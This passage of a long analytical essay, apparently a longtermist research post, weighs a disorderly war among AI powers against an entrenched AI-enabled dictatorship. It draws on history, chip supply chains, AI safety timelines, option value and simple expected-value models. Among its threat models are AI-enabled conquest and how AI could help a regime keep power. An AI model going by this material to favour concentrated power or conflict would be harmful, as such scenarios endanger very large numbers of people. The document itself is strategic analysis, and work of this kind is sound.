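Better archaeological evidence has since been published, and it suggests that four is too low. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 cases from 31 premodern societies and places each on a scale from shared to autocratic rule, using 27 indicators that can often be read from ruins. A palace much larger than ordinary houses counts towards autocracy, as does public art that glorifies a dynasty, while large open squares and council halls count towards shared rule. A society's population and region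 were poor predictors of its position on the scale. Feinman says in the Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026) that some societies elsewhere were as democratic as Athens and Rome.

The sample cannot show what share of all societies were democratic, because the researchers chose familiar, well-documented cases, mostly in Europe, Asia and North America. But a broader survey points the same way. More than half of a standard sample of 186 societies had local governing councils, according to a Cato Institute review of work by David Stasavage, one of Feinman's co-authors. Stasavage called early democracy "something that occurs naturally" in Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021).

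In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage argues that medieval European rulers needed their subjects' consent because they had no strong bureaucracy to collect taxes, whereas rulers in China and the Middle East had one and could more easily do without consent. A ruler without officials does not know what people produce, and people who can move away are hard to coerce. This explanation fits the aftermath of a collapse fairly well, since survivors of a great war would have few tax offices and a lot of empty land. But a ruler who still had working drones and AI could measure the harvest from the air and find anyone who left.

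Village councils are also far from modern democracy, which Stasavage describes as citizens trying to control a powerful government that rules a whole country. They are even further from humane values, since people can govern through an assembly and still keep thousands of slaves, as the Athenians did.

### Memory, ruthlessness and warning shots

OscarD thinks memories of the past could help bring back democracy and humane values. If rebuilding took tens or hundreds of years, people in places such as Australia would probably still remember democracy and want it back. They might also remember that slavery is wrong. OscarD is much less sure that such memories would last for thousands of years.

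OscarD also questions how we judge our own values, since people in every age tend to approve of the values they grew up with, and the Romans probably thought they had made moral progress too. OscarD still finds the case for real moral progress very strong, and so expects later values to slip part of the way back towards the historical average.

The kind of people who survived would also matter. Ruthless people might do best in the first months, when survival could depend on looting, but over several years, communities that shared work and food would probably outlast lone raiders. More participatory societies have tended to recover better from large volcanic eruptions and similar catastrophes. But a group can be generous to its members and merciless to strangers. Tomasik warns that a rebuilding civilization might keep internal peace through this kind of loyalty or through authoritarian rule.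 Cooperation within groups is therefore weak evidence against MacAskill's prediction, which concerns impartiality as well as trust.

In a footnote to *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says he thinks the disaster would teach people to be more careful, but only to a limited extent. He observes that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and that confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. Beckstead adds that people tend to learn about the particular danger they have just experienced. For example, people treated the 1918 influenza as a reason to prepare for pandemics, but not as a warning about nuclear weapons.

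OscarD expects values about as good as today's and a society that is probably democratic, though less so on average than ours. This view of democracy is closer to MacAskill's than the tone of the reply suggests. Both expect society to be less democratic, and they differ mainly about how much less and how confident anyone should be.

### Which society would set the pattern

Even if most surviving societies were tyrannies, democracy might still spread if the first society to industrialize was free. OscarD argues that a free society would likely be first because democracy and inclusive institutions support long-run growth, citing *Why Nations Fail* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The fastest-growing society would then spread its institutions to the rest of the world.

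That book's theory has an exception that weakens the argument. According to a passage quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, "extractive" institutions, in which a small group exploits everyone else, can also produce growth when an economy is far behind the technological frontier. After a collapse, everyone would be far behind the old frontier. The survivors would spend their first decades or centuries copying old machines, which a dictator can order people to do. Free societies might have a clear advantage only after the old technology had returned, and by then a dictatorship could have conquered them.

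The world wars are the best modern evidence on how a great conflict changes governments elsewhere. Gunitsky argues in *Aftershocks* that democracy, fascism and communism all spread in waves after sudden changes in the power of the leading states. He thinks a rising power spreads its own kind of government by forcing it on other countries, rewarding those that adopt it, or succeeding so visibly that others copy it (discussed in Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, 2019).

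| Shock | What spread | How | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Democracy | Europeans copied the victorious United States | Many of the new democracies failed |
| Great Depression | Fascism | Germany's recovery won admirers while America's system lost them | Military defeat in 1945 |
| Second World War | Democracy and communism | American aid in the west, Soviet force in the east | A divided Europe |
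| Soviet collapse | Democracy | Moscow stopped propping up its allies, and others copied the winners | Some of the new democracies failed |

On this account, whether war spreads freedom or tyranny depends on who comes out ahead, which is why OscarD's claim about the southern democracies matters so much. The theory predicts a democratic wave if they are the strongest powers left, but an autocratic one if a dictatorship keeps more of its factories and AI systems than anyone else.

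The pattern may not hold after a much larger war. The United States left both world wars with its industry intact and could afford to help others, whereas a nuclear war might leave no clear winner. Edelstein also asks whether upheavals at home sometimes cause the shocks, as the Soviet Union's internal decline did, instead of resulting from them. Democratic waves also tend to recede, because countries adopt democracy in the excitement of the moment without the institutions to sustain it. Survivors who remembered elections but had no courts, newspapers or honest officials would face the same problem. Such waves also have sources other than war. Gunitsky (2018), in *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, counts thirteen democratic waves over more than two centuries, some of which spread between neighbouring countries without any change among the great powers.

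### How disasters change the power of ordinary people

The Black Death killed 30 to 60 per cent of Europeans between 1347 and 1351 but left land and buildings intact. Workers became scarce, so landowners had to compete for them. In western Europe, wages rose for about 250 years and serfdom weakened. In much of eastern Europe, landowners instead tightened their control over workers.

The size of the loss may explain part of the difference. If a few workers die, landowners can agree not to hire each other's serfs and can pay to have runaways caught. If half of them die, landowners gain so much by breaking the agreement that it collapses. German-speaking Europe is a good test because no single ruler governed it and the death toll varied almost at random among places equally exposed to trade. Towns were more likely to introduce local elections by 1500 where the plague killed more people. The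 same areas gave fewer votes to the antidemocratic Conservative Party in 1871 and to the Nazis in 1930 and 1932. Unmeasured factors could explain a correlation across nearly six centuries, but the pattern appears in several periods.

The plague gave workers power because there was plenty of land for each of them. This precedent is encouraging about a pandemic but much less so about a nuclear winter, when years of cold would make food scarcer than workers and whoever held the grain stores could dictate terms to everyone else. Even after a pandemic, AI could remove the workers' advantage, since a landowner with robots would not need to compete for labour.

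Disease has not always favoured freedom. Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld (2013), in *Pathogens and Politics*, report that a high historical prevalence of infectious disease predicts authoritarian government. One of their tests covers 90 small-scale and traditional societies, and measures authoritarianism partly by whether people can check or remove their leaders. The study concerns diseases that people live with for generations, whereas the Black Death was a sudden shock, so the two results can both be true. A collapse could bring an epidemic at first and then persistent disease, during centuries without clean water or medicine.

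War has had mixed effects too. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* compares differences in house size at ancient sites with and without fortifications, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are equal and approaches 1 when one household has nearly everything. In societies with less collective government, fortified sites were more unequal. The coefficient rose temporarily from 0.200 to 0.270 in south-eastern North America, and from 0.299 to 0.406 in south-western Asia, where the increase lasted. Fortifications and house sizes are only rough measures of war and concentrated power. Still, the result suggests that conflict makes already unequal societies more unequal, and that a society's institutions before a war affect how the war changes it.

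### Whether disorder ends in concentrated rule

People who would rather risk disorder than dictatorship assume that disorder would not end in dictatorship too. Suppose a conflict leaves a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives and rebuilds, but half of the rebuilt worlds fall under a single regime as lasting as the one people had hoped to avoid. The chance of an open future is then 45 per cent. If nearly all of the rebuilt worlds fell under such a regime, the people killed in the conflict would have died for almost no gain in the chance of an open future.

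There are good reasons to expect strongmen. Frightened people will often accept a ruler who can stop the killing, and Beckstead worries that an authoritarian regime could take root during a long period of weakness. Feinman and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of autocracy was how rulers financed their power. According to the Field Museum, rulers who lived off mines, trade routes, slave labour or plunder tended to be autocrats, while those who depended on broad taxes or community labour were more likely to share power. For the first years after a collapse, the main sources of wealth would be warehouses, fuel depots and scrap, which a gang can seize and guard without anyone's consent. Power might become easier to share once these supplies ran out and rulers had to live off what people grew.

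History has examples of both outcomes. China's Warring States fought for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered the rest in 221 BC and created a centralized empire. Qin's dynasty soon fell, but later dynasties kept much of its system of government. When the western Roman Empire broke up, by contrast, no one reunited its territory for long, and the weak rulers who followed had to summon assemblies.

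Neither outcome was a world government. Disorder has very often produced local tyrants, but unlike a worldwide regime, they have rivals and would still face the pressures that ended most past dictatorships. The historical record therefore does not support the strongest version of the claim, that disorder leads back to the danger people were trying to escape.

History is less reassuring about a war that ruins most countries and spares one. A single state with working chip factories and AI, surrounded by starving neighbours, would have a lead that no ancient conqueror had. It might not try to conquer the world. The United States did not try when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. But AI, unlike the atomic bomb, could also help a state govern the territory it conquered and stay in power. The case for accepting disorder is therefore weakest where the damage is most uneven, and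 a war that left several regions about equally strong would be safer in this respect.

### Temporary harm at the wrong moment

Beckstead's worst outcomes involve a culture that becomes permanently bad, but most of the historical evidence is about changes that faded. Fascism spread for little more than a decade, and Germany and Japan became stable democracies soon after their defeat. Someone could reasonably conclude that values damaged by a war would recover in a few generations, and that the damage would hardly matter over humanity's whole future.

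ALLFED's David Denkenberger objected to this in a comment on OscarD's post. He argued that even if democracy and good values would eventually return, a world that was worse for a while would be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian regime, which could make itself permanent. If artificial general intelligence arrived during that period, the values people held then could also shape its goals, and those goals might be permanent too.

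If half of the damage to a society's values healed every 50 years, about 76 per cent of it would remain 20 years after the war and about 6 per cent after 200 years. A quick industrial recovery would help people survive, but it could also put powerful AI in the hands of people who had lived through the war, or whose parents had. After a very slow recovery, the memories of democracy on which OscarD relies might have faded. The best interval before powerful AI returned might be a century or two, but nobody knows how fast values recover, and nobody could choose the interval.

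Some preparations would help however long the interval is. OscarD suggests storing moral and political writing alongside engineering manuals in archives meant to survive a collapse. Plans for emergency food may help more. Governments that expect to feed their people have less reason to ban trade or seize their neighbours' harvests, and people who have not had to fight over food are more likely to trust strangers afterwards.

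## Whether a second attempt at advanced AI would go better

A society that recovers from a war among AI powers will sooner or later be able to build advanced AI again. If it handles the technology no better than today's governments and companies do, the war will have postponed the danger without reducing it.

The risk of a second attempt depends partly on how far the first one got. Suppose advanced AI is either easy to control, with a 5 per cent risk of disaster at each attempt, or hard, with a 50 per cent risk, and the two cases are equally likely. The first attempt then carries a risk of 27.5 per cent. If people had built such AI safely before the war, their success would make the easy case more likely, and the risk of a second attempt would fall to about 21 per cent. If the war broke out before anyone had built it, survivors would have no such evidence. The calculation assumes survivors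 would be as skilled and careful as their predecessors, but that would depend on how much the war destroyed.

### How much of the chip industry would survive

The most capable AI models need huge numbers of specialized chips, which very few places can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC runs six major factories around a single science park in Hsinchu, where more than 600 technology companies and research bodies also work. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and the Taipei Times (2023) named the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of these machines.

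A limited war may hardly interrupt this industry, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. That cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, which supplies much of Taiwan's electricity. It also blocked exports from a region that produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Epoch AI still expected chip production to continue, because electricity cost TSMC less than 3 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and the company could outbid almost any other buyer. Iranian strikes also disrupted Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have held more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres.

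That reasoning relies on working markets and open sea routes elsewhere, so it would not hold in a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Much depends on whether the engineers survive and where they are. King's College London describes Taiwan's advantage as decades of accumulated knowledge, dense networks of suppliers and an unparalleled workforce. TSMC has had to fly thousands of workers to Arizona to train local staff. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company now plans 12 factories and a research centre there. The shorter estimate becomes more plausible if more of these factories are running before a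 war. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that nobody could maintain Taiwan's factories without foreign machinery, so capturing them would help an invader less than it might seem.

AI development could continue before new chip factories were built. Data centres outside the war zone would still work, and engineers could keep improving their methods on the chips they had. China's own chip factories might also survive a war over Taiwan, and Meituan has already trained a competitive model on Chinese chips.

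| Damage | What remains | When frontier development could resume | What people would still know about AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited war away from the main chip regions | Nearly everything | Almost at once | Nearly everything |
| Destruction of Taiwan's chip industry | Models, most data centres and less advanced factories | Soon on existing chips, but 20 months to 15 years for chips as good as TSMC's | Most of it, though governments might keep it secret |
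| A worldwide collapse | Scattered chips and copies of models | Probably decades after basic industry returns | Whatever people had printed or kept copying |

In the last case, survivors would first have to restore the industries that supply chipmakers with pure silicon, precise optics and hundreds of chemicals. Getting from the transistor (1947) to ChatGPT (2022) took 75 years the first time. Survivors could probably do it faster. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects a rebuilt society to invest heavily in recovering its predecessor's knowledge, because anyone who knew which technologies would succeed could make a fortune. That incentive would bring AI back sooner, even if nobody had recovered the knowledge needed to control it.

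### How long models and chips would last

A model is a file of numbers. One with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. People all over the world have downloaded open-weight models, so even a very destructive war would probably leave some copies intact.

Those copies would not last long unattended. A solid-state drive without power may start to lose data after a few years. Hard disks keep data longer, but their moving parts can seize. Magnetic tape lasts roughly 30 years in good storage. A community with working computers could preserve a model by copying it to another drive every few years, as long as it had replacement drives.

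Chips would wear out as well. If survivors took over a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about 35,000 would be left after ten years and about 4,000 after thirty. Keeping some switched off as spares would stretch the supply, though the cooling and power equipment would need parts too. Since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, survivors might be able to use old models for a generation after losing the ability to train new ones.

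Knowledge of how to build AI may survive better than knowledge of how to make it safe. The central lesson of the past decade, that large neural networks improve with more data and computing power, can be stated in one sentence. Safety researchers know many smaller things, such as which tests a model can cheat and which training methods have backfired, and a few thousand people carry much of this in their heads. However, some of the methods that make models follow instructions are similar to those that make them capable, so a society that rediscovered one might soon find the other. Printing the most important safety papers and storing them in several countries would be a cheap precaution.

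### What a delay would be worth

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to learn how to control it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* weighs the benefit of delay against the chance that something else destroys humanity's future in the meantime. The paper guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, it calculates that nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural hazards together add about 0.003 points a year. By these figures, a year's delay prevents about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

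Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies add up to about 8 per cent over the century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. Spread evenly, the 8 per cent is 0.08 points a year, still much less than one point. But the paper treats such risks as arriving with particular inventions, so a delay might do great harm at once if it let a very dangerous invention arrive before AI could help defend against it.

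A delay caused by war would also reduce the risk from AI less than a peaceful one. Suppose the risk starts at the paper's 50 per cent and war postpones superintelligent AI by 20 years. If safety research continued at full speed, the risk would fall to 30 per cent, but at a quarter of that speed it would fall only to 45 per cent. If the war had also destroyed ten years' worth of earlier progress, the risk would rise to 55 per cent. The survivors might also face another war during the delay. At a quarter of the normal speed, a year of research lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, so a yearly risk of extinction above 0.25 per cent would cancel the benefit.

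*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a deliberate delay by a company that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable AI and research into safety. The paper sets a limit close to a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month, and in its main scenario the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows. With all computing power devoted to safety, research halves the danger every 2.9 months, so the company would need about 17 months to meet the limit. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were half as productive as the paper assumes, the company would need about 34 months.

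Gan finds that a company can pause for safety research and then catch up, partly because its computing power keeps growing while it waits. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. War would instead reduce the company's computing power. If it lost three quarters of its chips, it would need twice as many as it had left to keep to its original path, so it would have to slow down, and commanders who wanted better weapons would probably cut safety research first. Pausing development also does nothing about the danger from models already in use, and after a limited war many of them would be running military systems.

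The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system they need to control. He imagines very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This preference for short pauses may not suit someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future, because his paper considers only people alive today, many of whom would die of age or illness during a long wait. But if he is right about how safety research progresses, a war that stopped work years before AGI existed would add time when it was least useful for safety.

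*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* favours a much longer pause and warns that even five years might not be enough. It proposes limits on both computing power and research into better algorithms, because progress in one can make up for limits on the other. Bombing chip factories would limit only computing power.

After a deep collapse, surviving algorithms could make the second arrival of AI more abrupt than the first. Suppose the best methods of 2026 need a thousandth of the computing power that older methods need for the same result. A society that had kept those methods could build a given system about ten doublings of computing power earlier than one that had to discover them, or 20 years earlier if computing power doubled every two years. People would have fewer generations of weak AI to learn from before they faced a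 dangerous system.

### Whether governments would heed the warning

Survivors would at least know from experience that the danger was real, whereas today's governments have to judge warnings about AI largely from forecasts and laboratory tests. People who had lost their families in a war over AI might accept inspections and limits that seem politically impossible now.

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that war speeds up the development of technology, makes governments take greater risks to get it first, and leaves them too hostile to cooperate. His main evidence is that countries have developed nuclear weapons because of international conflict. The Second World War led to the Manhattan Project, India built its bomb after conflict with China, and Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Pakistan's response is especially worrying because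 the defeated side in an AI war might also conclude that it had needed better weapons.

He started with countries that sought the bomb and then looked for an earlier conflict, so his list leaves out countries that went through a war and chose not to seek it. Germany and Japan lost the deadliest war in history and have never built nuclear weapons, although both have the necessary industry. But they had American protection, and survivors of a worldwide war might have no protector.

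Governments would probably rush AI development most if they came to see AI as decisive while they were still fighting. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret "Manhattan Projects" and little room for safety research. It adds that the two sides might delay AGI significantly if they sabotaged each other thoroughly enough. The delay would have limited use for safety, because researchers on opposite sides could not share what they learned.

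The bombing of Hiroshima is the clearest example of an event that warned the whole world about a new weapon. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency should control atomic energy, but it would give up its own bombs only once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Both governments knew how destructive the weapons were, but neither trusted the other enough to give up an advantage.

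The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had better results. Within ten months, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link and joined Britain in a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the Soviet arsenal grew more than tenfold before it peaked in 1986, when the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons. The test ban also did not cover underground tests, which were harder to verify. The crisis made governments more willing to accept limits they could check and that did not weaken them against their rivals.

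The governments that had to negotiate also survived both warnings intact. After a major AI war, some of those governments might no longer exist, and others might have lost the diplomats and scientists who could design a treaty. Survivors might disagree about what had gone wrong. A country that believed it had suffered an unprovoked attack would be more likely to blame its enemy than to blame the race for AI.

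AI may be easier to control after a war than nuclear weapons were in 1946, at least for a while. If only two or three advanced chip factories were left, inspectors would know where to look, and everyone would notice if another were built. The best time for an agreement would be before the industry had spread again. But the country with the working factories would have to accept limits while it was ahead, which the United States was reluctant to do in 1946. Stockpiled chips and copied models would also be much harder to count than factories.

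### Rebuilding with AI, and who would control it

AI models that survived the conflict could help people long before anyone could build new ones. Unlike the ordinary books that Dartnell found unsuitable, a model could adapt its advice to the tools and materials survivors had, translate a foreign manual and answer follow-up questions. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop, which a solar panel can power.

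An offline model's mistakes could be deadly. A bad recipe for canning meat, for example, can cause botulism. Survivors would therefore need printed references to check the most dangerous advice, and the model would work best as a supplement to a library.

AI that controlled robots could do much more. A pandemic that killed most workers would leave the robots unharmed, and copies of one system could supply the skills of every trade. If the survivors had one millionth of today's industrial capacity, and robots could double it every year by building more robots and factories, they would regain today's level in about 20 years, far sooner than in any estimate based on the first Industrial Revolution.

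The calculation assumes that the robots can make everything they need. If they cannot make chips, their numbers will stop growing once the stored chips run out. If war came before anyone had built an automated economy that could reproduce itself, survivors would have useful machines, but the machines could not multiply on their own.

If robots could reproduce the whole economy, the resulting fast growth would greatly increase the advantage of starting first. If two otherwise equal groups each grow by 2 per cent a year, one that starts five years earlier is about 10 per cent larger. If both double every year, it is 32 times as large. The first group could use that lead to occupy the best mines and ports before anyone else could compete for them. It might not need to conquer its neighbours, because people who depended on its machines for food and power would find it very hard to refuse its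 terms.

The first group's lead could shrink if it ran short of metals or energy, or shared its technology. Its rulers might well choose to share, but everyone else would depend on that choice. Slower rebuilding would give other groups more time to catch up, though more people would die waiting for food and medicine.

Governments could reduce this conflict by placing the means of recovery in several regions before any war, so that no single group would have them all. Stores of seed, hand tools, manuals and modest offline AI models would be fairly safe to spread. Self-reproducing factories would be much more dangerous, because anyone who controlled them could also make weapons.

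Such preparations might also affect whether a war begins. Tomasik warns that measures to help people recover from disasters could make disasters more likely, because people would take less care to avoid them. A government with its own hidden store of robots and AI might expect to recover first and so have less reason to fear a war. A store shared with its rivals would not give it that advantage, because the rivals would recover too.

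## How to weigh the deaths against the chances kept open

Anyone who would risk a disorderly war to avoid an entrenched dictatorship is accepting many deaths, perhaps billions, in exchange for a chance that the survivors will build something better than the dictator would have allowed. To judge that exchange, we have to decide how much the chance is worth and whether anyone may sacrifice other people's lives for it. Economists have worked out how to value such chances when less is at stake, such as when deciding whether to clear a forest.

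### What an open choice is worth

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the basic model. In each of two periods, an owner decides whether to preserve or develop some land. Development is irreversible, and the owner learns the second-period value of each use only when that period begins.

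Suppose that clearing a forest for crops is worth 40 points in the first period and 50 in the second. Keeping the forest is worth 20 in the first period. By the second period, there is a 40 per cent chance that someone has found a valuable medicine there, which makes the forest worth 120. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is worth only 10.

| Decision | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
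|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Keep it forever | 20 | 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 10 = 54 | 74 |
| Keep it now and decide later | 20 | 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 50 = 78 | 98 |

An owner who had to decide for good today would clear the forest, since clearing it is worth 90 points and keeping it is worth 74. Waiting is worth 98, because the owner can keep the forest if the medicine turns up and clear it if not. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, measures the benefit of waiting against the best immediate decision, which gives 98 minus 90, or 8 points. Fisher's measure is the value of the information to an owner who has already kept the forest, which is 98 minus 74, or 24 points. Neither figure assumes that the owner dislikes risk.

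The benefit of waiting disappears if the owner learns nothing in the meantime. Keeping the forest would then be worth 74, and the owner should clear it. The benefit also disappears if someone else seizes the land before the owner decides. As Fisher explains, postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker will learn something and still be free to act on it.

Even when both conditions hold, option value may be small compared with other considerations. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

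A forest owner who waits still has the whole forest, but a disorderly conflict would destroy much of what people wanted to keep. The OECD chapter discusses a similar difficulty in climate policy, where waiting avoids spending money that can't be recovered but allows warming that can't be reversed. Disorder and dictatorship both involve irreversible losses, because nobody can bring back the dead and perhaps nobody could remove the dictator. So the fact that dictatorship closes off choices is not enough to show that war is better.

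### Whether the people who hold the choice would use it well

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a related argument about human extinction. If we are unsure whether settling other planets would be good, we could avoid extinction now and leave the decision to wiser descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this strengthens the case for survival, but only a little.

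Leaving the decision to later generations helps only if they would decide better than we would. They might have better values, understand the consequences better, or be more willing and able to act together on moral reasons. They would probably have to do fairly well on all of these to resist the strong economic temptation to settle space when doing so would cause harm. But people that wise would probably settle space in a decent way if they went ahead. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not use the option to hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated the value of that option at 0.07, in a rough model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

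The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same objection more bluntly, arguing that if the inhabitants of a terrible world had the motivation and coordination to stop what was going wrong, the world would probably not be so terrible. One commenter adds that keeping options open appeals most to the person who will choose, and that humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that person wants.

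These writers were comparing survival with extinction, but their objection applies to a disorderly conflict too. Survivors might be free of any world government and still be unable to stop an arms race with their neighbours, or to remove the warlord who controls the grain. A worldwide dictator would have more choices than anyone in history, but nobody else would have any. The argument for disorder must therefore show that survivors would probably choose better than a dictator would, not just that more people would be choosing.

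### Comparing the two outcomes

A simple formula can combine the chances of survival, rebuilding and choosing well. Let an uninterrupted good future be worth 1 and extinction 0. A disorderly conflict is then worth

(1 − *e*) · *r* · *q*

where *e* is the chance that the conflict escalates to extinction, *r* is the chance that survivors rebuild, and *q* is the share of humanity's good prospects that the rebuilt society keeps. An entrenched dictatorship is worth

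*u* + (1 − *u*) · *d*

where *u* is the chance that it ends well, for instance because the regime falls or the rulers reform, and *d* is what it is worth otherwise.

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a war among AI powers. If *e* is 0.05, *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, the conflict is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. If *u* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, the dictatorship is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. With these numbers, the conflict is much the better outcome before we count the deaths. The table shows how the results change when one or more of the numbers change.

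| Change to the starting values | Conflict | Dictatorship | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.44 | Conflict |
| *e* rises to 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Conflict |
| *e* rises to 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Dictatorship |
| *r* falls to 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | Dictatorship |
| *q* falls to 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.44 | Dictatorship, barely |
| *e* is 0.2, *r* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.44 | Almost equal |
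| *u* rises to 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.76 | Dictatorship |

The order reverses if *e* rises above 0.39, *r* falls below 0.58 or *q* falls below 0.51 while the other values stay at their starting points. That value of *e* is well above what the forecasters' figures imply for either nuclear or AI catastrophes, although none of the forecasters considered a war that combined the two. Moderate pessimism about all three numbers has the same effect as extreme pessimism about one. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, recovery is likely and the survivors' values would be only somewhat worse may still find the two outcomes about equally bad.

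*q* already includes option value. Suppose the rebuilt society has a 60 per cent chance of choosing well and keeping all of humanity's prospects, and otherwise keeps half of them. Then *q* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. If the survivors had no chance of choosing well, *q* would be 0.5 and conflict would have no advantage over dictatorship. Calculating the value of a conflict with *q* at 0.8 and then adding a bonus for the choices it keeps open would count option value twice.

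The scale also starts with extinction at zero, but a cruel enough dictatorship could be worse than extinction and have a negative value. If *d* were −0.5, the dictatorship would be worth −0.05, and even certain extinction would be slightly better. A conflict could also be worse than extinction. *On the prospects of longtermism* warns that a recovery might be too weak or too short to make up for the suffering before it, partly because survivors might keep fighting over scarce resources. People who care most about preventing suffering therefore cannot assume that it is always better for some people to survive.

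Some philosophers would set *q* and *d* very differently. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, examines the idea that nearly all likely futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. One argument for this idea is that any reasonably good civilization would gradually discover what is best and pursue it. If so, a rebuilt society that became reasonably good would have a *q* near 1, however rough its beginnings. The essay rejects the argument, partly because people might discover what is good and not care. An immortal dictator could even avoid learning about morality so that he wouldn't change his mind. The essay concludes that a stable dictatorship could be anything from the worst possible society to the best. Any single value for *d* is therefore a crude average.

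### From outcomes to policies

A policy that makes conflict more likely may be wrong even if conflict is a better outcome than dictatorship. With the starting values, a conflict loses 0.32 of the good future and a dictatorship loses 0.56. Removing one percentage point of dictatorship risk therefore justifies adding up to about 1.8 points of conflict risk, or only about 1.1 if *e* is 0.3.

Suppose a government can put the strongest AI in a single international project or let it spread.

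| Policy | Chance of dictatorship | Chance of disorderly conflict | Chance that neither happens | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.93 |
| Let AI spread | 2% | 25% | 73% | 0.91 |

The single project comes out slightly ahead, although it carries five times the risk of dictatorship, the worse outcome. Spreading AI lowers that risk by 8 percentage points, which would justify at most about 14 extra points of conflict risk, but in this example it adds 20. These probabilities are also invented. Anyone making a real decision would also have to consider whether the good outcomes are equally good under both policies.

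*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which central control is the worse choice. Terrorists may soon have biological weapons that create a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian habits and the loss of cultural diversity would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. In the essay's calculation, preventing extinction adds 0.01 and the loss of quality takes away 0.05, so the world government leaves humanity 0.04 worse off. Someone following a rule of minimizing existential risk would choose it anyway, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

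The result depends on the danger lasting only a century. If the 1 per cent risk returned every century, the total chance of extinction would pass 5 per cent within six centuries, and the world government would start to look like the better choice. So whether a diffuse world could eventually become safe matters as much as how dangerous it is at first.

### Deaths now and lives later

The analysis so far has not counted the deaths for their own sake. The best-known argument that they matter less than what follows them is Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone and so ends its future. He likened civilization's whole possible history to a single day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

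The comparison of the two wars can mislead people who prefer disorder. It makes a war with survivors look much less terrible than extinction, but the same reasoning makes any added risk of extinction look much worse. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives lie ahead, adding one percentage point of extinction risk means 10<sup>14</sup> fewer future lives on average, more than 12,000 times the number of people alive today.

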